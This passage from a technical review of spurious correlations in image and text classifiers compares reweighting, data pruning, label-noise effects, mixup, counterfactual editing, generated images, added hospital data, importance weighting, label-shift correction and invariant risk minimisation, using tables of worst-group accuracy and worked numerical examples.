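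With 10% of the Waterbirds training images, this procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 81.15% to 91.91%, a gain of 10.76 points, according to the results table. The paper's text gives the gain as 11.33 points in one place and 10.44 in another. Average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. The worst-group gain would be about 6 points over the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, which used group labels for tuning.

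The next table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for several ways of choosing the subset. EL2N, a common difficulty score, is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. The method in the fourth column uses group labels to select as many rare-group images as fit, then fills the rest of the subset at random.

| Share of images kept | Random | Highest EL2N | Rare groups first, with group labels | Two-stage scores |
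|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| 20% | 73.4 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| 60% | 78.0 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 80% | 79.4 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Finding the rare groups accounts for most of the gain. A 10% subset holds 479 images, enough for all 240 with unusual backgrounds and 239 others, so the two kinds are almost equal in number. At 20%, unusual backgrounds make up only a quarter of the subset. The best size therefore depends on how large the rare groups are, which a user without group labels does not know. The choice is not critical here, because selecting images by the two-stage scores beats training on all of them at every subset size.

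Leaving out hard birds on usual backgrounds seems to matter less. The method does this at 40%, 60% and 80%, where it led the selection with group labels by about 2, 0 and 2 points. High EL2N scores also worked well on Waterbirds, but at 10% they failed on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. Worst-group accuracy there was 35.2%, compared with 73.2% for training on all the images and 79.4% for the two-stage scores.

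On a version of Coloured MNIST, Fazla and Hashemi report 83.4% for their method and between 71% and 77% for most older ones. This lead is hard to interpret because their version has ten classes, while several of the older scores are identical to those Garg and colleagues list for a version with five.

Even with a subset of 10%, training takes about twice as much computation as plain ERM, much the same as JTT. Scoring takes 1.1 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the final network makes as many updates as it would on the full data. However, the subset can be reused. Three other types of network trained on the same Waterbirds images gained between 8.1 and 15.8 points.

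### Deletion after training

Someone who discovers the harmful examples only after training might hope to remove their influence without retraining from scratch. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested whether this works for patterns that occur in very few training images. They added a small shape or a patch of random noise to between one and several thousand images of one class, in data sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

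On all three data sets, this share rose significantly once three training images contained the strongest noise pattern. Natural patterns had a similar effect in five of nine trials. In these, a setting such as autumn appeared in only ten training photographs, all of the same kind of object, and networks became significantly more likely to predict that object for other photographs with that setting. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

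Yang and colleagues tried to remove the examples' influence from a trained network using incremental retraining and influence functions, which estimate how the weights would differ if the examples had been absent. They report that neither was effective. An L2 penalty on the weights during training and random noise added to the inputs both weakened the learned association with little loss of accuracy, but no method removed it completely.

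Error-based methods do not help with such patterns. If three images of the digit 0 carry a yellow square and no other image does, the square never causes a training error, so it gives JTT no examples to upweight. The pruning experiments differ from later deletion because they remove examples before the network has learned from them. A user who finds harmful examples late should remove them and retrain from scratch.

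### Group labels in the validation data

JTT needs no group labels for training, but its results depend on $\lambda$ and on when training of the first network stops. In the published results, such settings were chosen using a validation set with group labels. Average validation accuracy is a poor substitute for those labels. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, plain ERM has the highest average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and UMNIST. If the validation set had the same mix of groups as the data behind those averages, choosing by average accuracy would probably select ERM.

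Published scores suggest that group labels for validation matter a great deal, but the scores do not come from a controlled comparison. Garg and colleagues list EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 87.3% and mark the method as using group labels for validation. Fazla and Hashemi list it as 77.2% and mark the method as using none. Both tables give EIIL the same score on Coloured MNIST, 72.8%, despite these different markings, so at least one must have marked that result wrongly.

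The controlled comparison by Idrissi and colleagues is better evidence. Every method in it lost at least 10 points when settings were chosen by average accuracy. Error-based methods have at least as many settings to choose, so they are unlikely to be less sensitive to how those settings are chosen.

The classification tree also creates groups in the validation data, so it needs no group labels there. It sorts validation images by their predicted branch and uses the lowest accuracy among the branches to choose settings and decide when to stop splitting. Garg and colleagues found that this measure closely followed true worst-group accuracy on their data sets. Like the tree itself, the measure depends on the branches matching the real groups. If they do not match, it no longer measures worst-group accuracy, and the user has no independent way to detect the problem.

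Fazla and Hashemi took the training settings for each data set from earlier papers instead of tuning them. Some of those papers may have used group labels to choose the settings, so even this method may benefit from group labels indirectly. A new data set has no published settings to copy, so a few thousand group labels for validation are more useful than a more elaborate way of guessing the groups. If nobody knows what the spurious feature is, examining the errors of an early-stopped network is an easy way to look for it.

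### Label noise and rare groups

Wrong labels undermine all error-based methods, because mislabelled examples and examples from rare groups can both have a high loss. Methods for spurious features give high-loss examples more weight, while many methods for label noise discard them.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show birds on unusual backgrounds, and that annotators mislabel 10% of each group. An early-stopped network that predicts from the background misclassifies every photograph whose recorded label conflicts with the background. If all the labels were correct, giving those errors a weight of 19 would balance the backgrounds. The table shows the effect of the same weight with noisy labels. The last column shows the effect of small-loss selection, which discards the 100 examples with the highest losses because the user knows that 10% of the labels are wrong. That column is calculated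 on the assumption that all the errors have similar losses.

| Photographs | Number | Network's prediction matches the recorded label | Total weight in JTT | Number kept by small-loss selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, correct label | 855 | Yes | 855 | 855 |
| Usual background, wrong label | 95 | No | 1,805 | About 27 |
| Unusual background, correct label | 45 | No | 855 | About 13 |
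| Unusual background, wrong label | 5 | Yes | 5 | 5 |

Of the 140 errors, 95 are mislabelled photographs of a common kind. After reweighting, wrong labels make up 51% of the total weight, so a network that recognised every bird correctly would be counted as wrong on more than half of it. Small-loss selection reduces the share of wrong labels from 10% to 3.6%, but it also discards about 32 of the 45 correctly labelled birds on unusual backgrounds. The selection methods in LNMBench lost rare classes in a similar way.

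The formula for the share of rare-group examples among the errors also applies here, with the noise rate in place of $\varepsilon$. Wrong labels outnumber rare-group examples among the errors when the noise rate exceeds the rare groups' share of the data. On Waterbirds, 5% noise is enough. Users should estimate the noise rate by relabelling a random sample before giving errors more weight.

### Why noise favours the spurious feature

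Label noise also makes plain ERM rely more on the spurious feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove this for linear models with many more features than examples, when the core feature would classify all the clean data correctly. Like Sagawa and colleagues in their account of memorisation, they count the examples that each rule leaves for the model to memorise.

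Let $\gamma$ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and $\eta$ the noise rate. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise the $\eta n$ wrong labels. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise every example whose recorded label conflicts with that feature. The second number is larger, and the difference is

$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\big]-n\eta=n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

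With 1,000 photographs and $\gamma=0.95$, the spurious rule leaves 50 more examples to memorise when the labels are clean, 40 more with 10% noise and 25 more with 25% noise. Training favours small weights, and memorising an example adds to them. Let $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ be the weights that the two rules place on their own features. The spurious model has the smaller weights overall, with high probability, if

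$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example. Noise lowers the right-hand side, so a smaller advantage in simplicity is enough for the spurious feature to win. More data raises it. Simulations by Qiao and Low agree with both predictions. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, a linear model generalised almost perfectly to the rare groups when the labels were clean. Its error there rose much faster than in the common groups as they added noise, and fell again with more data.

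### Methods that resist both problems

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and the related method V-REx were candidates for solving both problems at once. They need no group labels, but they do require a record of which environment each example came from, such as a particular hospital or camera site. IRM penalises a model unless the same classifier is best in every environment. Qiao and Low show that this penalty also hinders memorisation. At a penalty strength of 100, their formula implies that an update lowers the score for the recorded class, instead of raising it, whenever that score is between about 0.01 and 1.26. This makes the confident scores that memorisation requires hard to reach, much as the losses that limit margins do.

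On Coloured MNIST with added label noise, IRM and V-REx were clearly more accurate than ERM, and the gap widened as the noise increased. Group DRO was nearly as accurate as IRM and V-REx after 5,000 training steps, but after 20,000 it had memorised the wrong labels, as ERM had.

These advantages did not carry over to real photographs. The next table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, before and after Qiao and Low changed 10% of the training labels. In the columns headed "four groups", each group counted as an environment, so even ERM gave the groups equal weight. In the other columns, the methods used only two environments, whose mixes of groups differed slightly. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

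| Method | Waterbirds, four groups | Waterbirds, two environments | CelebA, four groups | CelebA, two environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7 → 61.4 | 81.5 → 64.6 | 88.1 → 63.1 | 71.7 → 65.4 |
| Mixup | 88.0 → 56.9 | 79.8 → 61.8 | 86.9 → 61.7 | 71.1 → 64.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.9 → 61.9 | 82.6 → 65.6 | 87.6 → 63.0 | 71.9 → 61.7 |
| IRM | 87.0 → 58.8 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 75.4 → 62.4 |
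| V-REx | 87.4 → 59.2 | 78.3 → 66.6 | 89.3 → 60.2 | 73.9 → 69.9 |

Every method lost between 4 and 31 points of accuracy, and none was best in every case. V-REx did best with two environments and noisy labels, but did worse than ERM with four groups. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too little training to memorise much, and that their two environments were too similar for IRM and V-REx to distinguish core from spurious features. They tried only 20 combinations of settings for each method, and their Group DRO scores on clean data are well below those of Sagawa and colleagues, so better tuning might change the ranking.

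Label noise also cancelled the benefit of knowing the groups. With clean labels, ERM did 5.2 points better on Waterbirds and 16.4 points better on CelebA when it was given all four groups than without them. With 10% noise, it did 3.2 and 2.3 points worse. This is probably because weighting the groups equally magnifies a few labelling mistakes. Five or six of the 56 waterbirds on land would have wrong labels, and each would have about 21 times the weight of an average image.

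A person can usually tell at a glance whether a high-loss example is mislabelled or from a rare group, which an automatic method cannot do. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, checking the 140 errors at ten seconds each would take about 23 minutes. The checker would correct 95 wrong labels, leaving five in the set, and identify 45 birds on unusual backgrounds. Giving those 45 photographs a weight of about 21 would then balance the backgrounds. Qiao and Low did not test this combination of checking and reweighting, and it works only if the first network relies on the spurious feature enough for the rare groups to appear among its errors.

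## Adding, editing and generating training examples

Reweighting changes how much existing examples count but adds no new ones. The network still trains on only 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, even if each gets 21 times the usual weight, and it can memorise them. Reweighting also can't help a group that has no examples. New examples can help in both cases if they contain combinations of label and spurious feature that are rare or missing in the training set.

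### A group with no examples

This invented training set contains no photographs of waterbirds on land. One model classifies every photograph by the bird, while another classifies every bird on land as a landbird and uses the bird's appearance only when the background is water.

| Group | Photographs | Errors of the first model | Errors of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 0 | 0 |
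| Landbirds on water | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0 | None possible | None possible |

Both models have zero weighted error under any weights, and their worst-group training errors are also equal. In deployment, the second model misclassifies every waterbird on land. Adding ten photographs of waterbirds on land to the training set would raise its training error to 4.8%, and giving each of them a weight of 10 would raise its weighted error to a third. Reweighting therefore becomes useful once the group has some examples, but not before, which is why resampling did so badly when Park and colleagues removed every example of one group from Coloured MNIST.

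### Mixing pairs of examples

The cheapest source of new examples is the training set itself. Ordinary mixup blends random pairs of examples. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, restrict which examples may form a pair. Their method, LISA, needs a record of each example's domain, which in Waterbirds is the background:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a random mixing share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
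2. With a chosen probability, pair each example with one that has the same label but a different domain. Otherwise, pair it with one that has the same domain but a different label.
3. Blend each pair and train on the result:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives a picture with both backgrounds and the label "waterbird". Blending a waterbird with a landbird, both on land, gives a picture labelled 60% waterbird and 40% landbird, and the background cannot explain that split. For text, Yao and colleagues blend a network's internal representations instead of the words.

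Pairing by label also reweights the data. Each of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water is paired with one of the 56 on land, so each image on land is used about 19 times per pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent and helps separate the effect of reweighting from that of blending.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
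| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Reweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary mixup with reweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

Ordinary mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, so blending examples without a rule for choosing pairs does not help there. LISA beat reweighting on all four data sets, but by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds. The ERM and reweighting scores for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, and the well-tuned subsampling of Idrissi and colleagues did about as well as LISA on Waterbirds.

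LISA cannot fill an empty group, because the group has no examples to mix. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested LISA on a version of MetaShift in which cats and dogs never share a background in training. Cats appear with sofas and beds, dogs with benches and bikes, and the test animals are on shelves. LISA scored 59.8% on the worst group, reweighting 60.5% and ERM 62.1%. Blending a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed still gives a cat indoors. Wu and colleagues warn that mixing within a label can even strengthen a correlation, because it enlarges the majority.

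### Editing texts by hand

A person can create a missing combination by changing as little of a text as possible. Suppose that a collection of film reviews contains 300 negative and 100 positive reviews of horror films, so the word "horror" predicts a negative label. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give an editor each review and ask for the smallest changes that reverse its verdict. "A dull horror film with wooden acting" becomes "a gripping horror film with superb acting".
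2. Ask a second person to label the edited review without seeing the intended label, and discard it if they disagree.
3. Train on the originals and the edited versions together.

If all 400 edits pass, 400 positive and 400 negative reviews contain "horror", and the word no longer predicts the label. The same is true of every other feature the editors left alone, including ones nobody suspected. The editors therefore need to know what determines the label, but they don't have to identify the spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a model normally gets no explicit information about what defines a class, and an edited pair supplies some of it.

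Another kind of edit keeps the verdict and changes the suspected feature, such as by replacing "horror" with "comedy". This is easier to automate, but someone has to name the feature first. Both kinds can introduce new correlations. If the editors write "superb" in every positive version, that word becomes a spurious feature. Editing 1,000 reviews would also take about 67 hours, assuming four minutes per review, before the second person checks them.

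### Generating images

An image generator can produce combinations that nobody has photographed, but its plain samples do little to break the correlations in a biased data set. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) explains that a generator trained on such data copies them. Mao, Cha and colleagues instead applied the same changes of viewpoint and background to images of every class. Their network reached 39.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set that lacks several of ImageNet's correlations, which they describe as a gain of over 9% on the published benchmark.

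Newer methods edit existing training images with text-to-image models. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, repaint the object and keep the background. They call the method diffusion-driven balancing (DDB):

1. Train a network with plain ERM and select the images with the lowest losses in each class. Most of these belong to the common groups.
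2. Tune the generator's text input on 20 to 40 images per class, so that it can paint that class.
3. Find the object in each selected image with a segmentation model, and paint an object of the other class in its place. A waterbird on water becomes a landbird on water.
4. Discard an image if the ERM network's prediction hardly changes, or if the repainted region does not account for the change.
5. Retrain on the original and new images, with an adjustable weight on the new ones.

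The user has to name the object so that the segmentation model can find it, but does not have to name the spurious feature. Tuning still requires group labels in the validation data.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the object and painting four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds these are two kinds of water and two kinds of land, so the user must already know that the background is the spurious feature. The background matches the label in 95% of the 4,756 original images in the paper's copy of the data, but in only half of the new ones. If no image were discarded, it would match in 59% of the enlarged set. The number of *different* waterbirds seen on land would rise from 56 to 1,074, an increase that reweighting the original images could not produce.

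They first use the images to train the network's features, without labels. Let $z_u$ and $z_v$ be the feature vectors of one bird on two generated backgrounds. The loss for this pair is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_u,z_v)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne u}e^{\text{sim}(z_u,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is 0.2 and the sum covers every other image in the batch. The loss is low if the two versions of the bird have similar features and images of other birds do not. Yadav and colleagues then train the classifier with Group DRO, which needs group labels.

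Wu and colleagues' DISC, which is unrelated to the label-noise method of the same name, requires less knowledge of the spurious feature. They generated 200 pictures of each of 224 concepts, such as "bed" or "stripes". During training, DISC identifies concepts whose influence on a class varies between clusters of the data, and blends pictures of them into photographs of the other classes without changing the labels. For example, a photograph of a dog with a bed faintly blended in is still labelled "dog". The user has to supply the list of candidate concepts, but it can be incomplete. When "sofa" and "bed" were left out, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell by only 0.2 points, because related concepts such as "bedrooms" took their place.

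### How much generated images help

The table shows worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from the comparison by Yadav and colleagues. DaC is an older method that recombines objects and backgrounds from different training images. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, two contexts absent from the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
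| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 59.8 | 81.9 |
| DaC | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| DDB | 88.4 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| New backgrounds with feature training | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds, generating images barely improved on what Group DRO and last-layer retraining achieve with the existing images. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the feature training and gave the generated images directly to Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for Group DRO without the generated images. On NICO++, their method and last-layer retraining performed equally well.

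MetaShift is different because cats and dogs share no background in its training set. DaC, DDB and the newest method all create the missing combinations, and they beat Group DRO by at least 11 points. Their order is less certain because the smaller test group has 201 images, for which Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 10 points. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also report better results for DDB than those in the table, with 93.0% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on MetaShift.

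### Correlations that come from the generator

A generator can add its own correlations to the data. If it tends to produce long hair when prompted for blond hair, the blond men it generates for CelebA will usually have long hair, and a network trained with these images can still associate short hair with not being blond.

The traces of editing can also become a spurious feature. In DDB, nearly all repainted waterbirds are on land and nearly all repainted landbirds are on water. A network that detects repainting could predict the class that matches the background in ordinary photographs and the other class in repainted ones. It would then classify almost all the training images correctly but still misclassify unedited photographs of waterbirds on land. Painting both kinds of background around every bird, as Yadav and colleagues did for Waterbirds, removes this shortcut.

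DDB still outperforms ERM when some of the generated images are bad. Without the filter in step 4, DDB's worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift. ERM scored 74.6%, 42.2% and 67.0%. The filter had rejected 299 of 400 attempts to turn dogs into cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing from the photograph. None of the test images came from the generator, so the networks must have learned more than the traces of its editing.

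Systematically biased images are a different problem from failed ones, however. Wu and colleagues name the generator's biases as a possible limit on their method, but none of these experiments gave the generator a known correlation and measured how much of the gain remained. Until someone runs that test, a user should inspect a sample of generated images from each group and measure worst-group accuracy only on real images.

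### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

Real data from a new source avoid the generator's biases, but the source itself can become a spurious feature. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on chest X-rays from one hospital data set with networks trained on two, testing both on both hospitals. Four data sets and nine labels gave 108 combinations. The groups were the sick and healthy patients of each hospital. In 47 combinations (43%), adding the second data set lowered worst-group accuracy, although it made the training data more like the test data.

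They propose a difference in disease rates as the cause. The table uses their figures for pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, in CheXpert and PadChest. The last column adds an invented finding that is five times as common in patients with oedema as in those without.

| Training data | X-rays | With oedema | Share with oedema | Chance of oedema given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 192,000 | About 49,900 | 26.0% | 64% |
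| PadChest | 100,000 | About 1,200 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Both, hospital unknown | 292,000 | About 51,200 | 17.5% | 52% |

A network trained only on CheXpert learns to diagnose oedema when it detects the finding. A network trained on both CheXpert and PadChest does the same if it can't distinguish the hospitals. If it can, it lowers its training loss by predicting a 64% chance of oedema for CheXpert patients with the finding and 6% for PadChest patients with it. At a cut-off of 50%, it then misses the PadChest patients who have both oedema and the finding.

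Networks can easily distinguish hospitals. Compton and colleagues found that networks could separate two pairs of data sets with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each X-ray. In 37 of the 47 cases where the larger training set did harm, combined accuracy rose for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other, and fell for the remaining patients. This pattern is good evidence for the shortcut, because a general reluctance to diagnose disease would have raised accuracy for healthy patients at both hospitals.

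Whether the shortcut is a failure depends on the target. As long as oedema stays that rare in PadChest, 6% is the more accurate probability for a patient there, and a model that uses it can perform better on average. The shortcut can stop working at a new hospital, as may have happened to Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. Part of the difference in rates may also come from how each hospital's labels were made, which would be concept shift.

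The obvious remedy is to equalise the disease rates by removing healthy patients from the data set with the lower rate. In the oedema example this would leave about 4,700 of the 100,000 PadChest images. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second data set had hurt, but only 33 of them ended up better than training on one hospital. It also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second data set had helped, probably because it discarded so much data.

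### Choosing what to collect

Collecting more examples of the rare group is more efficient than enlarging the whole data set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so doubling their number by unselective collection would take about 4,800 new photographs. A photographer who looks for them needs only 56, but must know that the background matters. The new photographs should also come from several places and cameras, so that the model does not learn one photographer's habits as a new spurious feature.

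Hospitals adding training data usually have to choose between whole sources. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training cases from each. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at one site and lowered it by 0.01 at another. They ranked the possible additions by similarity, using a classifier trained to distinguish one hospital's records from another's. For one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data alone, 0.855 with data from the three most similar hospitals added and 0.826 with data from the three least similar added.

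The ranking is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUC when a model moved between hospitals was $-0.30$, which explains about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the change. The ranking also did not reliably predict how added data would affect worst-group accuracy. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this accuracy from 58% to 83% at one site and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, which Shen and colleagues attribute to small samples.

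A later study of intensive care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), found that the number of patients from a group in an added data source did not predict whether accuracy for that group would improve. Choosing the source with the most such patients is therefore not a reliable way to help the group. At one hospital, added data improved accuracy overall and for White patients, but accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell significantly.

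### New data or new weights

None of these papers compares new data with reweighting for equal effort, but the results suggest trying rebalancing first if every group has examples. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining needs 532 labelled images and a few minutes of fitting. Painting four backgrounds around each of 4,756 birds was only 0.2 points better, and takes about 53 hours at an assumed ten seconds per image. If a group has no examples, as in MetaShift, the results suggest adding some first. Real examples are safer than generated ones where they can be found.

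The trainer should test a sample of data from a new source before paying for all of it. The trainer can fit one model to the original data, one to both sources and one to both after balancing, then compare their worst-group accuracy on real test data from each place where the model will be used. This test is needed even when the data are balanced, because in the X-ray experiments 27% of the balanced combinations still did worse than the original hospital's data alone.

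## Preparing for deployment data that differ from the training data

A model often has to work at a new hospital, in a new year or with new equipment, where nobody can list the groups that will matter. The available methods then depend on what the user knows about deployment. In the table, a domain (also called an environment) is one source of data, such as a hospital or a camera site.

| What the user has | Method | What it assumes |
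|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled deployment inputs | Importance weighting | The relation of label to input stays the same |
| Unlabelled deployment inputs | Label-shift correction | The inputs within each class stay the same |
| Labelled deployment examples | Retraining or correcting the model on them | The new labels are representative |
| Several labelled training domains | Invariant risk minimisation | Core features predict the label equally well everywhere, and spurious ones do not |
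| Several labelled training domains | Feature alignment | Features that look alike across domains have the same relation to the label |
| A guess at the size of the shift | Optimisation over a ball of distributions | Deployment lies within the chosen distance |
| A tolerable level of loss | Robust satisficing | Smaller shifts do less harm than larger ones |

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a weighted average over the training distribution equals the risk in deployment:

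$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose that 90% of the training photographs show animals by day and 10% by night, while deployment has 50% of each. Each day photograph then gets a weight of $0.5/0.9=0.56$ and each night photograph a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. One model misclassifies 5% of day photographs and 30% of night photographs, and a second misclassifies 10% of both. Plain ERM selects the first, because its average training error is 7.5% against 10% for the second. Weighted ERM selects the second, because weighting raises the first model's error to 17.5% and leaves the second's at 10%.

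Nobody knows the two densities for real inputs, but a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from deployment inputs, like the one Cai and colleagues use, can estimate the weights. If the two samples are equally large, an input's weight is the classifier's odds that it came from deployment. For example, if 10 of 100 training photographs and 50 of 100 deployment photographs show night scenes, the classifier should give a night photograph a 50-in-60 chance of coming from deployment. The odds are then 5 to 1, so the photograph's weight is 5.

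Unequal weights make the average noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 photographs, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the weighted sample gives about as much information as 360 equally weighted examples. If only 1% of the training photographs showed night scenes, that number would fall to about 40, and if none did, reweighting could not help.

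Plain ERM does as well as weighting when one model in the family is accurate on every kind of input and there is enough data to find it. Weighting can help when the family is too simple to contain such a model, as it did in Cai and colleagues' census experiment, where the data included too many young people. As with group weights, the effect of weighting mostly fades in a large network that fits every training example.

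### Label-shift correction

When class frequencies change, the trainer can estimate the new ones from the model's own predictions. The method needs a confusion matrix from held-out training data, which records how often the model predicts each class for each true class. Here is an invented one:

| | Truly sick | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts sick | 80% | 10% |
| Model predicts healthy | 20% | 90% |

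In training, 5% of patients were sick, so the model predicted "sick" for $0.8\times5+0.1\times95=13.5\%$ of them. In deployment it predicts "sick" for 24%. If $\pi$ is the new share of sick patients and the matrix still holds, then

$$0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.24,\qquad \pi=\frac{0.24-0.1}{0.8-0.1}=20\%.$$

With more classes, the same step requires solving one equation per class. The trainer can then retrain with a weight of $20/5=4$ for sick patients and $80/95=0.84$ for healthy ones. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a simpler option is to multiply its odds of sickness by $4/0.84=4.75$. This raises a predicted 30% chance of being sick to 67%.

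Dividing by 0.7 magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 deployment patients, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for the 24% and 3.8 points for the 20%. With a weak model that predicts "sick" for 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1, which would multiply the sampling error by ten.

The method gives wrong estimates when the data within a class change. If a new scanner raised the false-alarm rate among healthy patients from 10% to 20%, and 5% of patients were still sick, the model would predict "sick" for 23% of patients. The corrected estimate would be 19%. A small labelled sample would reveal the error.

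### Why concept shift needs new labels

A bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 shows what unlabelled data cannot reveal. For two classes, every model $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+D(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(h')+R_Q(h')\big].$$

For any two models in the family, the rate at which they disagree may differ between training inputs and deployment inputs. $D$ is the largest such difference over all pairs, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single model can reach on both distributions. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) explains that a large $\lambda$ means no classifier does well on both. Estimating $\lambda$ requires deployment labels.

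Suppose two clinics see identical patients, so $D$ is zero, but define an illness differently, so their labels conflict for 30% of patients. Any model is wrong about each disputed patient at exactly one clinic, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. A model with 5% error at the first clinic would have between 25% and 35% error at the second. No statistic of the inputs would reveal this increase, but 100 labelled patients from the second clinic would, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

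### Invariant risk minimisation

Without any deployment data, differences between training domains can show which features are unreliable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best for every domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every domain } e.$$

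This problem is too hard to solve directly. The usual version lets $\Phi$ output the score itself and adds a penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\beta\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative measures how fast a domain's loss would change if every score grew by the same factor. It is zero when the model's confidence is neither too high nor too low for that domain.

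On Coloured MNIST, a rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the training domain where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time. The derivatives of its loss with respect to a scale factor on its logits are $-0.087$ and $+0.087$ respectively. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has derivatives of zero, because shape is right 75% of the time in both domains. ERM selects the colour rule because its average logistic loss is lower, at 0.42 against 0.56. Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the average squared derivative, which outweighs that advantage once $\beta$ exceeds about 19.

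Nobody has to name the spurious feature, but its relation to the label has to differ between the training domains. If colour matched the label in 85% of examples in both domains, the penalty would be zero for either rule.

### Feature alignment

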